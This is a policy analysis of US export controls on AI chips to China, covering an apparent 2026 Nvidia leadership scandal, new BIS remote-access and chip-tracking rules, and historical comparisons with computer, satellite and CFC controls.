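Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was a major Nvidia customer. It already faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Then, on 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Nobody has proved the intelligence link, and China denies it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

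Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days, according to Lau and colleagues. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him on 23 November.

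The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027.

The government's handling of Megaspeed mattered more for export policy than Huang's personal conduct did. According to the Times, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats began to investigate whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. On the day Huang returned, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

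Two House committees questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. But Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who was in the room, said Huang conceded that some restricted chips had reached China. The Business Times notes that export law treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so Nvidia could be liable if it deliberately ignored warning signs.

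Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who used to work at the Defense Department, told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China and that some were at military research organisations. He also said Nvidia's export-control executives admitted to him in 2025 that they had not read news reports on how smugglers could get around the company's safeguards. Allen called Nvidia's efforts "embarrassing".

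Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Senators from both parties attacked him. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told Huang that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are", according to Hendrix's transcript.

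### Renting chips outside China

On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, BIS released a rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. BIS had required a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the subsidiary could still rent the chips from another company's data centre, in Malaysia for instance. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the new rule was meant to close this gap.

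Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined performance score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

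BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share a workload, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s in each of 20 data centres for a single training run. This approach might work if the company instead ran finished models for separate groups of users.

The rule also covers chips already in use. A foreign data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs permission from BIS if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. This addresses one of Ansari's criticisms of the earlier controls, which mostly applied when a chip was sold or shipped. Enforcement still depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, including those who rent through an intermediary.

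BIS also began requiring licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that certain American-owned recipients are excluded, subject to monthly reporting. The exclusion should spare Microsoft and Amazon much of the burden. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which both companies had opposed, and added a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

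The scandal probably did not produce the remote-access rule, although the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) mentions Huang's resignation alongside it. The National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials are unlikely to have drafted such a complicated rule in the 18 days after the first Times report. The scandal may have led them to release it sooner or made them less willing to soften it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also links the timing to predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's record.

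The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to its preamble. This may mean that the White House had lost some confidence in the Commerce Department, where Nvidia's general counsel had his closest contacts. If so, those contacts would have been less useful to Nvidia than they were during the H200 negotiations.

### Nvidia accepts tracking

The Chip Security Act addresses chips that are legally exported from the United States and then diverted to places they are not allowed to go. Eastland reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The burden on companies would depend on which mechanism Commerce accepted, since software that reports each chip's position would be more intrusive than an inventory that a customer updates and an inspector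 sometimes checks.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that nobody had tested chip tracking and that it might not be technically possible. On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to accept tracking. Neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

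Nvidia had introduced the software in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A customer installs a program on its servers, where it collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and newer chips, the software also uses cryptography to check that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). During a BIS audit, the customer can use the results to show which chips it has and where they are.

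Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They can show that a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur is now in Shanghai, but not which building it is in. They also cannot show who is renting the chip, so the rule on foreign data centres relies on customer checks instead.

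The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, about a ninth of the number BIS had approved for sale to China by May. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. It promised physical inspections and a chief compliance officer who would report to Huang. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes, however, that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

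Nvidia probably changed its position in November 2026 because it expected Congress to require tracking and wanted to influence how. The technology alone does not explain the change, since Nvidia was already promoting a tool to customers in 2025 that could verify a chip's location. A rule based on Fleet Intelligence would suit Nvidia, because the software already exists and the data goes to Nvidia first. AMD and newer chip designers might have to develop their own. This would be a modest example of Stigler's prediction that an industry will turn a regulation to its advantage once it can no longer prevent it.

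### Would the bills have survived anyway?

Scott agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. None of the three was law on 4 December, because both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and Trump had to sign it, though Congress has passed one every year for the past half century.

The support the bills had in January and July doesn't fully explain why they got this far, because the GAIN AI Act also had sponsors from both parties and negotiators still dropped it. The 2026 bills may have started from a stronger position, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three. But Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to intervene at the end of September, and the administration might have agreed without the scandal.

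Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quotes lawmakers and advocates in November who thought the scandal made the bills more likely to pass. Supporters of a bill have a reason to overstate its chances. Republican leaders' statements are better evidence, because negotiators could hardly have kept the bills in without their support. The Business Times reports that Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions in November and that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits highly probable.

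The scandal seems to have changed the bills' chances more than their contents. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes, and the 18-month period dates from July. One possible exception is a provision in the AI OVERWATCH Act against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. The April text doesn't include it, but senators may have added it before the scandal began.

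The election took place five days after the first Times report, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. The Business Times argues that the election gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the rules on their own terms before Democrats took over in January. This could explain the hurry in November, but not the committee vote ten months earlier. Lau and colleagues also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is weak evidence about exports, since voters who object to a nearby data centre may have no opinion on selling chips to China.

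Nvidia also had less business in China to defend. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling H200s there. Less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October 2026, less than 5% of the company's total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. On Olson's reasoning, a smaller loss justifies a smaller campaign. But Nvidia reported its highest quarterly lobbying spending for July to September. It still had a reason to oppose a law, which would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule if Beijing ever allowed more purchases.

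Culpepper's theory that business loses power when the public pays attention fits these events better than it fits the approval of the H200. In 2025 Huang had to persuade only the president, but in November 2026 he needed members of Congress to defend an unpopular company while the scandal was front-page news. Public attention cannot have created the opposition, because 42 members of a House committee had voted against Nvidia's wishes long before the scandal. But it probably made it much harder to remove the bills quietly.

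### One company and one man

The scandal could do so much damage because Nvidia and Huang represented the whole industry in the public debate. AMD had no known part in the Megaspeed affair, but the bills cover its chips too. It had gained access to China in 2025 through Huang's negotiations, and it suffered when he became a liability in 2026. If fifty American companies had been selling AI chips to China, the other 49 could still have argued against the bills after a scandal at one of them.

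This weakness comes partly from Nvidia's market share and partly from how it lobbied. TSMC has an even larger share of its market, but its chief executive is less of a public figure and its relations with Washington depend less on one friendship. Nvidia relied on Huang's access to Trump, which cost little and worked well as long as Huang was welcome everywhere. After his resignation, the company looked for Democratic lobbyists and lawyers.

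Nvidia would have been in trouble even without Huang's connection to Megaspeed. The case for selling advanced chips to most of the world while restricting China depends on the chips staying with the customers who bought them. Once Huang accepted that some chips had reached China, he could no longer answer the bills' supporters by saying that the existing safeguards worked.

### What Trump's support could do

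Trump stood by Huang throughout. Huang told senators that the president had called twice after Huang resigned, to ask about his family. He also said he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for his help. Warren said that Trump apparently owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, but Huang said he was unaware of any stake. A president might also want to stop a company that many Americans have invested in from losing a trillion dollars in value. If that was Trump's motive, it would be an example of the structural power Lindblom described, but Trump's reasons are not public.

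Huang got his job back with the president's help, but the bills had not been removed by 4 December. The president's help may even have made them harder to stop. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited the reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act, and Lau and colleagues write that it added momentum to the effort.

But Trump could support Huang without opposing the bills. He has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, which the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban outright. He would give up more on the H200, because the April text would end existing licences and require him to show Congress every new one. But BIS could approve H200 sales again once the administration had delivered its strategy and made the required certifications, so Trump could sign the defence bill and still help Nvidia sell to China later.

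## What made earlier controls on concentrated industries last or fail?

If Trump signs the defence bill with the AI OVERWATCH Act in it, part of the policy on chip sales to China will be set by statute instead of left to officials' discretion. That would make it harder to undo, but many reforms passed by Congress later had little effect. The political scientist Eric Patashnik has studied why some reforms last and others don't. His explanation can be tested against three older controls on industries with few producers: American export limits on fast computers, American export limits on satellites, and the international phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals.

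### After a rule passes

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other areas after Congress enacted them. They mostly served the general public at the expense of some organised group. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that most of these reforms later lost much or all of their effect. Congress sometimes left the original law in place rather than repealing it, but passed new measures that defeated its purpose, which Patashnik calls smothering.

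Airline deregulation was an exception. In 1978 Congress opened the industry to competition and arranged to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected airlines from it. Some of the carriers that had gained most from the old rules went bankrupt, while new ones entered and invested in routes suited to the new system. Anyone who wanted the old rules back had lost the agency and many allies. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the procedure for passing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists went back to the same committees and Congress opened new loopholes.

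How long an export control lasts depends partly on who has the power to change it. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the president wants to loosen a control. If the president can do so alone, the control has an 11% chance of lasting ten years. If Congress must also agree, and does so one time in five, the chance of loosening falls to 4% a year and the control has a 66% chance of lasting ten years. But needing Congress's agreement would also slow down a president who wanted to repair a badly written rule.

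A rule also needs someone who gains from keeping it. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), write that citizens may lose interest after a reform passes, just as the groups that lost prepare for the next fight. Laws that Congress passes in a crisis are especially vulnerable, because opponents can later argue that the danger is over. Reforms with widely spread benefits can still last if they create an institution that defends them or if some companies make money from them.

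In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said that policies also last longer when they lead businesses to make investments that are hard to reverse and that assume the policy will continue. For example, a company that has built a factory to comply with a rule may not want the rule repealed.

Patashnik also cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal programme has a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each year of its first decade. At that rate, 34 to 40% of programmes would end or change substantially within ten years. The research covers spending programmes, so it is only a rough guide to export controls, but it suggests that the AI chip controls, which began in October 2022, are still new enough to be vulnerable.

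### Computers and the rising limit

In the summer of 1993, American companies needed a licence to export any computer more powerful than one with a 33-megahertz Intel 486 chip, which a hobbyist could buy for about $1,000. The rules dated from the Cold War and required a licence for any computer rated above 12.5 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

That September the Clinton administration raised the limit to 194 MTOPS. It also raised the threshold for supercomputers, which faced stricter rules, from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. Industry lobbyists had asked for exactly these levels, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). An alliance of 13 computer companies had sent a series of chief executives to Washington over six weeks. After the chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the subject at a lunch, Clinton wrote a note telling his aides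 to be bolder. The new policy freed about $24 billion of exports from licensing.

In 1996 the administration sorted countries into four groups. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third, where sales of fast computers needed a licence.

| Announced | Limit for sales without a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
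| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Presidents revised the export limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, counting smaller changes, and raised them almost a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.

Faster chips explain part of the increase. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, a common estimate for the period, the limits would have had to rise about 40-fold in eight years to keep up. The 1993 limits were also badly out of date already, and engineers had learned to link many cheap computers into clusters that worked as one fast machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, when the limit was 28,000. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines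 no longer worked.

The increase to 190,000 is better evidence of the industry's influence. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a lobbying group, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a change and predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. President George W. Bush's report to Congress repeated the prediction and named ten manufacturers. When GAO contacted the ten companies in May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. The coalition's co-chairs were Unisys's head of government affairs and the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, which opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

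Commerce had not formally studied whether foreign companies could supply these machines. Its officials told GAO that the industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies. The industry was also losing few sales to the old limit. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these systems to China, Russia or India that year, according to the Defense Department.

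Commerce disputed GAO's findings. It said it had consulted companies and intelligence officials, and that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country forum that coordinates export controls, wanted to stop controlling computer hardware altogether. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but said fast computers had become impossible to control. An October 2001 Defense Department study contradicted this, finding that clusters were harder to run and performed worse than a single large machine. The industry's forecast was wrong, but GAO's own 2000 report supported its broader claim that the limits were losing their effect.

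Congress had tried to slow the increases with a defence act that became law in November 1997. The act required the president to justify each new limit to Congress and wait 180 days before applying it. An increase announced in the summer of 1999 therefore took effect only in late January 2000, according to Computerworld's *ITI pushes further export control relaxation*. The industry formed its coalition in response. *Advocate Summary* (2000), the notes of a researcher's interview with the coalition's coordinator, Dan Hoydysh of Unisys, records that the coalition first sought full repeal, met determined opposition in the armed services committees and then asked for a 60-day wait instead. Congress agreed to 60 days that autumn.

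Hoydysh said that ordinary people took no interest in the subject, so the coalition, which called itself CCRE, lobbied almost entirely within Washington. It also kept asking for higher limits. When the administration raised the limit to 28,000 in August 2000, CCRE welcomed the decision in a press release and said that another update would soon be needed.

The 1997 act was a weak safeguard for the limit Congress wanted to protect, and it made a performance measure that needed to change hard to replace. It required the president to assess foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found that Bush's report covered only foreign supply, and did so poorly, but the limit still went up. Because the act named MTOPS, Commerce said it could not switch to another measure without a new law, even though officials and companies agreed that MTOPS was outdated.

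### Satellites and the munitions list

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed soon after launch. Two of the satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, took part in reviews of the failures. According to The Space Review, a congressional inquiry concluded that these reviews had given China technical information without the required State Department licences. Loral's satellite business later accepted a $14 million fine.

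During the 1990s, the executive branch moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons under rules known as ITAR, to the Commerce Department's looser controls. Congress moved them back in the defence act for 1999 and also took away the president's power to choose their list, as Milbank's *ITAR Reform* explains. From 15 March 1999, a television satellite had the same legal status as a missile part, even if the buyer was a close ally.

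Satellite makers complained almost at once. The Space Enterprise Council, an industry group, said companies now needed licences for discussions with customers and even for insurance briefings, and that delays were costing them contracts. The rules also applied to foreign satellites that contained listed American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a European company, responded by building satellites without those parts. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) describes one that Thales was making for an Indonesian operator, to be launched on a Chinese rocket in 2009. In the same article, an executive at Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, said the company had cut its reliance on American parts because the licensing delays were "unacceptable".

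It is hard to establish how much business the United States lost. The best-known figures, which New Space Economy repeats from other publications, are a fall in America's share of the satellite market from 83% to about 50% by 2008 and up to $6 billion in lost sales between 1999 and the mid-2000s. But market share can fall even when sales don't. If American companies sell 83 of the world's 100 satellites, and foreign companies later expand the market to 166, the American share drops to 50% even though American companies still sell 83.

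The telecommunications crash after 1999 also reduced orders, and European manufacturers had merged into larger companies with support from governments that wanted their own space industry. Some customers would have moved to European suppliers whatever the American rules were. The satellites built without American parts are better evidence that the controls did some damage, because their makers cited licensing as the reason for the change, but they do not show how large the total loss was.

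The satellite industry waited more than a decade for relief. According to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*, the Obama administration's review of the munitions list could consider moving obsolete or widely available items to the Commerce list on its own authority, but it could not move satellites until Congress changed the law. This is good evidence that putting the control in statute mattered, since the same officials had more freedom with other goods on the list. But Congress had singled out satellites because they were controversial, so moving them might have taken longer anyway.

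The Pentagon finally changed its position. In April 2012, the Defense and State Departments' *Final Report to Congress* (2012) identified two types of satellite that were not purely military and should leave the munitions list. According to the news site Breaking Defense, these were communications satellites and some Earth-observation satellites. Members of Congress could now support the industry without seeming to overrule the military. In January 2013, Obama signed a defence act that repealed the 1999 provision, and new rules moved most of these satellites to the Commerce list in November 2014.

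The repeal removed the burden on sales to friendly countries, but the 2013 act still barred satellite exports to China and launches there, keeping the restriction that had prompted the original law. By two of Patashnik's tests, the 1999 provision should have been fragile, because no American industry had profited much from the controls and the scandal had long since left the news. Yet it lasted almost 14 years, probably because repeal needed a majority in Congress and few members wanted to be accused of helping China.

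### Why DuPont changed its mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company, was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market according to Dialogue Earth. A few other companies, such as ICI in Britain, made much of the rest.

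DuPont led the opposition to further controls from 1975 to 1986 (Smith 1998). During that time, it set up an industry group and publicly denied that the science justified cuts. The company later said it had believed that ozone loss would be gradual, so governments could wait for better research without causing harm.

DuPont then reversed its position and, from 1986, lobbied for a binding international agreement. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, the company's spokesman, Glas, urged other countries to ratify the treaty faster and begin considering stricter measures.

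New science was part of the reason DuPont came to support controls on CFCs. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the evidence that CFCs had caused it grew over the next three years. But *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont was also following its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the United States was threatening to restrict them on its own, and an international agreement would create a market for more profitable replacements.

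An example shows why DuPont would want the same rule everywhere. Suppose a refrigerator maker can buy a CFC for $1 a kilogram or a safer substitute for $4. It will choose the CFC, so no chemical company can recover the cost of a factory for the substitute. If only the United States bans CFCs, DuPont loses its American CFC sales while foreign refrigerator makers keep buying the $1 product from its rivals. If every large producing country bans CFCs, all customers have to buy the substitute, and the companies that can make it first will earn the most.

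Sources disagree about whether DuPont already had a substitute. Dialogue Earth writes that in 1976 the company identified HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, and in 1980 patented a way of making it. It concludes that technology made the political decision easier. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, calls the idea that a substitute was ready "simply wrong". *Lost in ozone again* (2011) quotes him as saying that the crucial advances came after governments decided on the 50% cut, and that the threat of regulation drove companies to make them.

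Both accounts can be partly right, because knowing that a chemical would work is different from being able to produce it safely and cheaply in large quantities. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new American rules began to look less likely. That supports Parson's view that companies invest in an alternative once they expect a rule. It also suggests that an industry's claim to have no alternative may be true at the time but stop being true a few years after governments act.

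The Protocol has since ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Its members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a producer could not avoid the limits by moving abroad. They also meet regularly to review the limits, and at meetings in 1990 and 1992 they replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out. The computer rules also had a review procedure, but it only loosened the limits.

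The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case of Patashnik's point about investment. Once DuPont and its competitors had built factories for the substitutes, cheap CFCs threatened their business, so an industry that had opposed the controls now had a reason to defend them. But many of the substitutes the industry had invested in were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to negotiate another agreement in 2016 to reduce them.

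### What AI chips have in common with these cases

| | Computers | Satellites | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 13 American companies in the 1993 alliance | A few American companies and their European rivals | DuPont with about 25%, and a few others | Nvidia with about 63%, Google with about 25% |
| Buyers' alternatives | Clusters of ordinary computers | Satellites without American parts | Substitutes, after the treaty | Huawei's chips, chips rented abroad, smuggled chips |
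| Legal form | Presidential decision after a report to Congress | Statute | Treaty | BIS rules, with a statute pending |
| Foreign competition | Some, mainly from Japan | Strong in Europe | Most producers under the same treaty | Huawei, short of chipmaking tools |
| Result | Limits rose almost a thousandfold | Lasted until 2014, and still applies to China | Production almost ended | Undecided |

The number of producers does not predict the result. The 13 computer companies would have averaged less than 8% of their market, and they persuaded a president in six weeks. The satellite industry had fewer companies and failed for more than a decade. Computer makers needed only the president's agreement, whereas satellite makers needed an act of Congress.

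The AI chip controls have so far worked most like the computer limits. BIS sets a performance threshold, chips improve, and the companies argue that the rule is out of date. Hoydysh said in 2000 that exports raise profits, which pay for the research that keeps America ahead, and Nvidia makes the same argument now. The January 2026 rule on the H200 was a milder step than the increases in the computer limits from 2000 to 2002, because the H200 still needs a licence, while those increases removed the licence requirement for the faster computers.

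The comparison with computers is weakest on clustering. In 2000, anyone could build a cluster from ordinary office computers, which dozens of companies made and no government could realistically restrict. Chinese companies can also combine many weak AI chips, but those chips come from a few factories, and the best of those factories need equipment that China cannot buy. BIS now also counts clusters, as in its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres.

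The bills of 2026 look more like the satellite law. In both cases, a scandal over China and a well-known American company pushed Congress to act through the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act also has support from both parties, which should help it last. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that later Congresses are more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone.

But the act would leave officials much more freedom than the satellite law did. BIS could eventually loosen the definition of a banned chip, and it could license the H200 again after making certain certifications. This would avoid keeping a technical measure in law for years after it has stopped being useful, but it would depend on honest certifications, and the computer reports of 2001 give reason for caution about that. The act would also require BIS to win a majority on an interagency committee before loosening the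 definition. That requirement is stronger than anything in the 1997 law, because other departments could stop the change instead of just criticising it afterwards.

The satellite case also raises the possibility that a rule could last while buyers find ways around it. European companies needed less than a decade to build satellites without American parts. Chip buyers would have a much harder task, since they would have to replace ASML's machines and TSMC's factories as well as Nvidia's designs. However, China has a stronger motive than European satellite makers had. The Europeans wanted to avoid paperwork and delays, while Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best chips at all.

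Of the earlier cases, CFCs are the least like AI chips. The Montreal Protocol changed what DuPont could sell, but its customers still needed refrigerants and bought the replacement. An export control bars Nvidia from selling to a customer without creating a new product it can sell them instead, and any demand that survives goes to Huawei. The closest parallel to DuPont is an American maker of chipmaking equipment such as Lam Research, which wants its foreign competitors to face the controls it already faces. But even Lam would prefer no controls, whereas DuPont came to prefer a world without CFCs.

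The cloud companies and AI developers that gain from restrictions on Nvidia can also grow without those restrictions, so they would lose less from repeal than a chemical company with a new factory. The government's 25% share of H200 sales gives the Treasury a small interest in allowing more exports, when a restriction needs support for limiting them.

Companies have also invested little in complying. Nvidia's tracking software and the cloud companies' customer checks cost far less than a network of chemical plants, and the companies could abandon them quickly. The largest investments the controls have encouraged are in China, where Huawei and its suppliers are building an industry to replace American chips. As that industry grows, Nvidia has fewer sales to win back and less reason to fight the controls, but the controls also hold China back less.

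## Would a less concentrated chip industry be easier to govern?

A dominant company has more reason to pay for a lobbying campaign than any one of fifty small competitors. A government that wanted weaker opposition to its rules might therefore welcome more chip suppliers. But it would have to inspect more companies, and buyers would have more chances to find one that ignored the rules.

### One, five or fifty suppliers

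Suppose three industries make the same number of chips, but one has a single supplier, one has five equal suppliers and one has fifty. As in the earlier lobbying example, a proposed rule would cost each industry $10 billion, and a $10 million campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. The regulator needs ten inspectors per supplier, and each supplier has a 5% chance of agreeing to sell to a smuggler. These numbers are illustrative.

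| | One supplier | Five suppliers | Fifty suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's gain from the campaign | $100 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Would a firm pay for it alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supply lost if the regulator shuts one firm | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| Inspectors needed | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Chance that a smuggler finds a willing seller | 5% | 23% | 92% |

Going from one supplier to five would barely reduce lobbying, because each firm would still gain twice what the campaign costs. Firms would stop funding the campaign alone only if there were at least ten of them, and with ten, the smuggler would have a 40% chance of finding a seller. Even fifty firms could share the cost through a trade association.

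The regulator's ability to punish a supplier improves much sooner as concentration falls. A regulator could hardly close the only source of chips, but it could close one of five equal-sized suppliers and lose a fifth of the supply until the others expanded.

The last row assumes that each supplier decides independently. Competition would probably make the problem worse, because a company that expects a rival to take a suspicious order has less reason to refuse it. But a smuggler can get fewer chips from a small supplier. If fifty equal firms together made 5 million chips a year, each would make 100,000, though that could still be enough to train a leading model.

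Having few chip designers has not prevented smuggling. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with sending about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it was a victim, and the indictment does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. The alleged scheme relied on companies that handle chips after Nvidia sells them, and these companies far outnumber chip designers.

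### Nvidia's rivals use the same factories

More competition in chip design would not make manufacturing less concentrated. Google designs its processors with Broadcom, and AMD has signed billion-dollar deals with AI labs and cloud companies, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. If Google, Amazon and AMD grew until they and Nvidia each had a quarter of the market, a president who wanted advice on AI chips could call four large American companies, but TSMC would still make the chips for all four, using ASML's machines.

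TSMC might become more powerful if four designers competed for its factory space, since each would have less bargaining power than one customer that bought most of it. Officials who wanted to know how many AI chips existed could still ask one manufacturer.

If the four designers each held a quarter of the market, each would still have enough at stake to lobby alone. But Google and Amazon also run cloud businesses that need chips, so the four would disagree more often about which rules to oppose. That could weaken the industry's lobbying without making the regulator's job much harder.

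A 2024 case shows how useful the manufacturing step can be to a regulator. Analysts found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei accelerator, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered it. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was subject to the AI export controls unless its designer or packager met certain conditions. The controls had failed at TSMC, but BIS could address the problem with a rule for a few manufacturers instead of investigating every company that designs chips.

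### Regulating the companies with the least influence

Washington could apply more of its rules to foreign suppliers, which have less influence in Washington than Nvidia does. High-bandwidth memory is a good candidate because Huawei needs it and most of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. China reportedly asked for looser controls on this memory, which suggests that the controls were having an effect.

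Restrictions on memory or lithography machines limit how many chips a country can make, but a regulator cannot use them to find out who is training a model or to make a developer test it for dangerous abilities. That requires help from developers and data-centre owners, including Microsoft and Amazon, which each spend more on lobbying in Washington than Nvidia does.

Foreign suppliers also have their own governments to defend them, as the Dutch campaign for ASML showed. And trade bargaining can undo a control even when the companies involved are not politically prominent, as apparently happened with chip-design software in 2025.

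### How long will manufacturing stay concentrated?

Some proposals would build the rules into the chips. A chip might count its own operations or drop to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Ansari describes one design that puts 10,000 small security circuits on an H100. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the circuits would need to be larger to resist attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use to steal its secret keys.

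The bigger problem is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If work began at the start of 2027, the chips would reach that point sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A government can require the features only while it has authority over nearly everyone who can make advanced chips. If an unregulated manufacturer began selling comparable chips in 2030, buyers who did not want monitoring could buy from it. Ansari therefore argues that the schedule leaves "essentially no margin for delay".

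But the argument depends on how long manufacturing will stay concentrated, which Ansari does not estimate. The paper's description of chip manufacturing is from 2023, and the experts it cites disagree about China. One describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas, including EUV lithography, while another says some Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Both could be right if China can make good chips, but only in small numbers.

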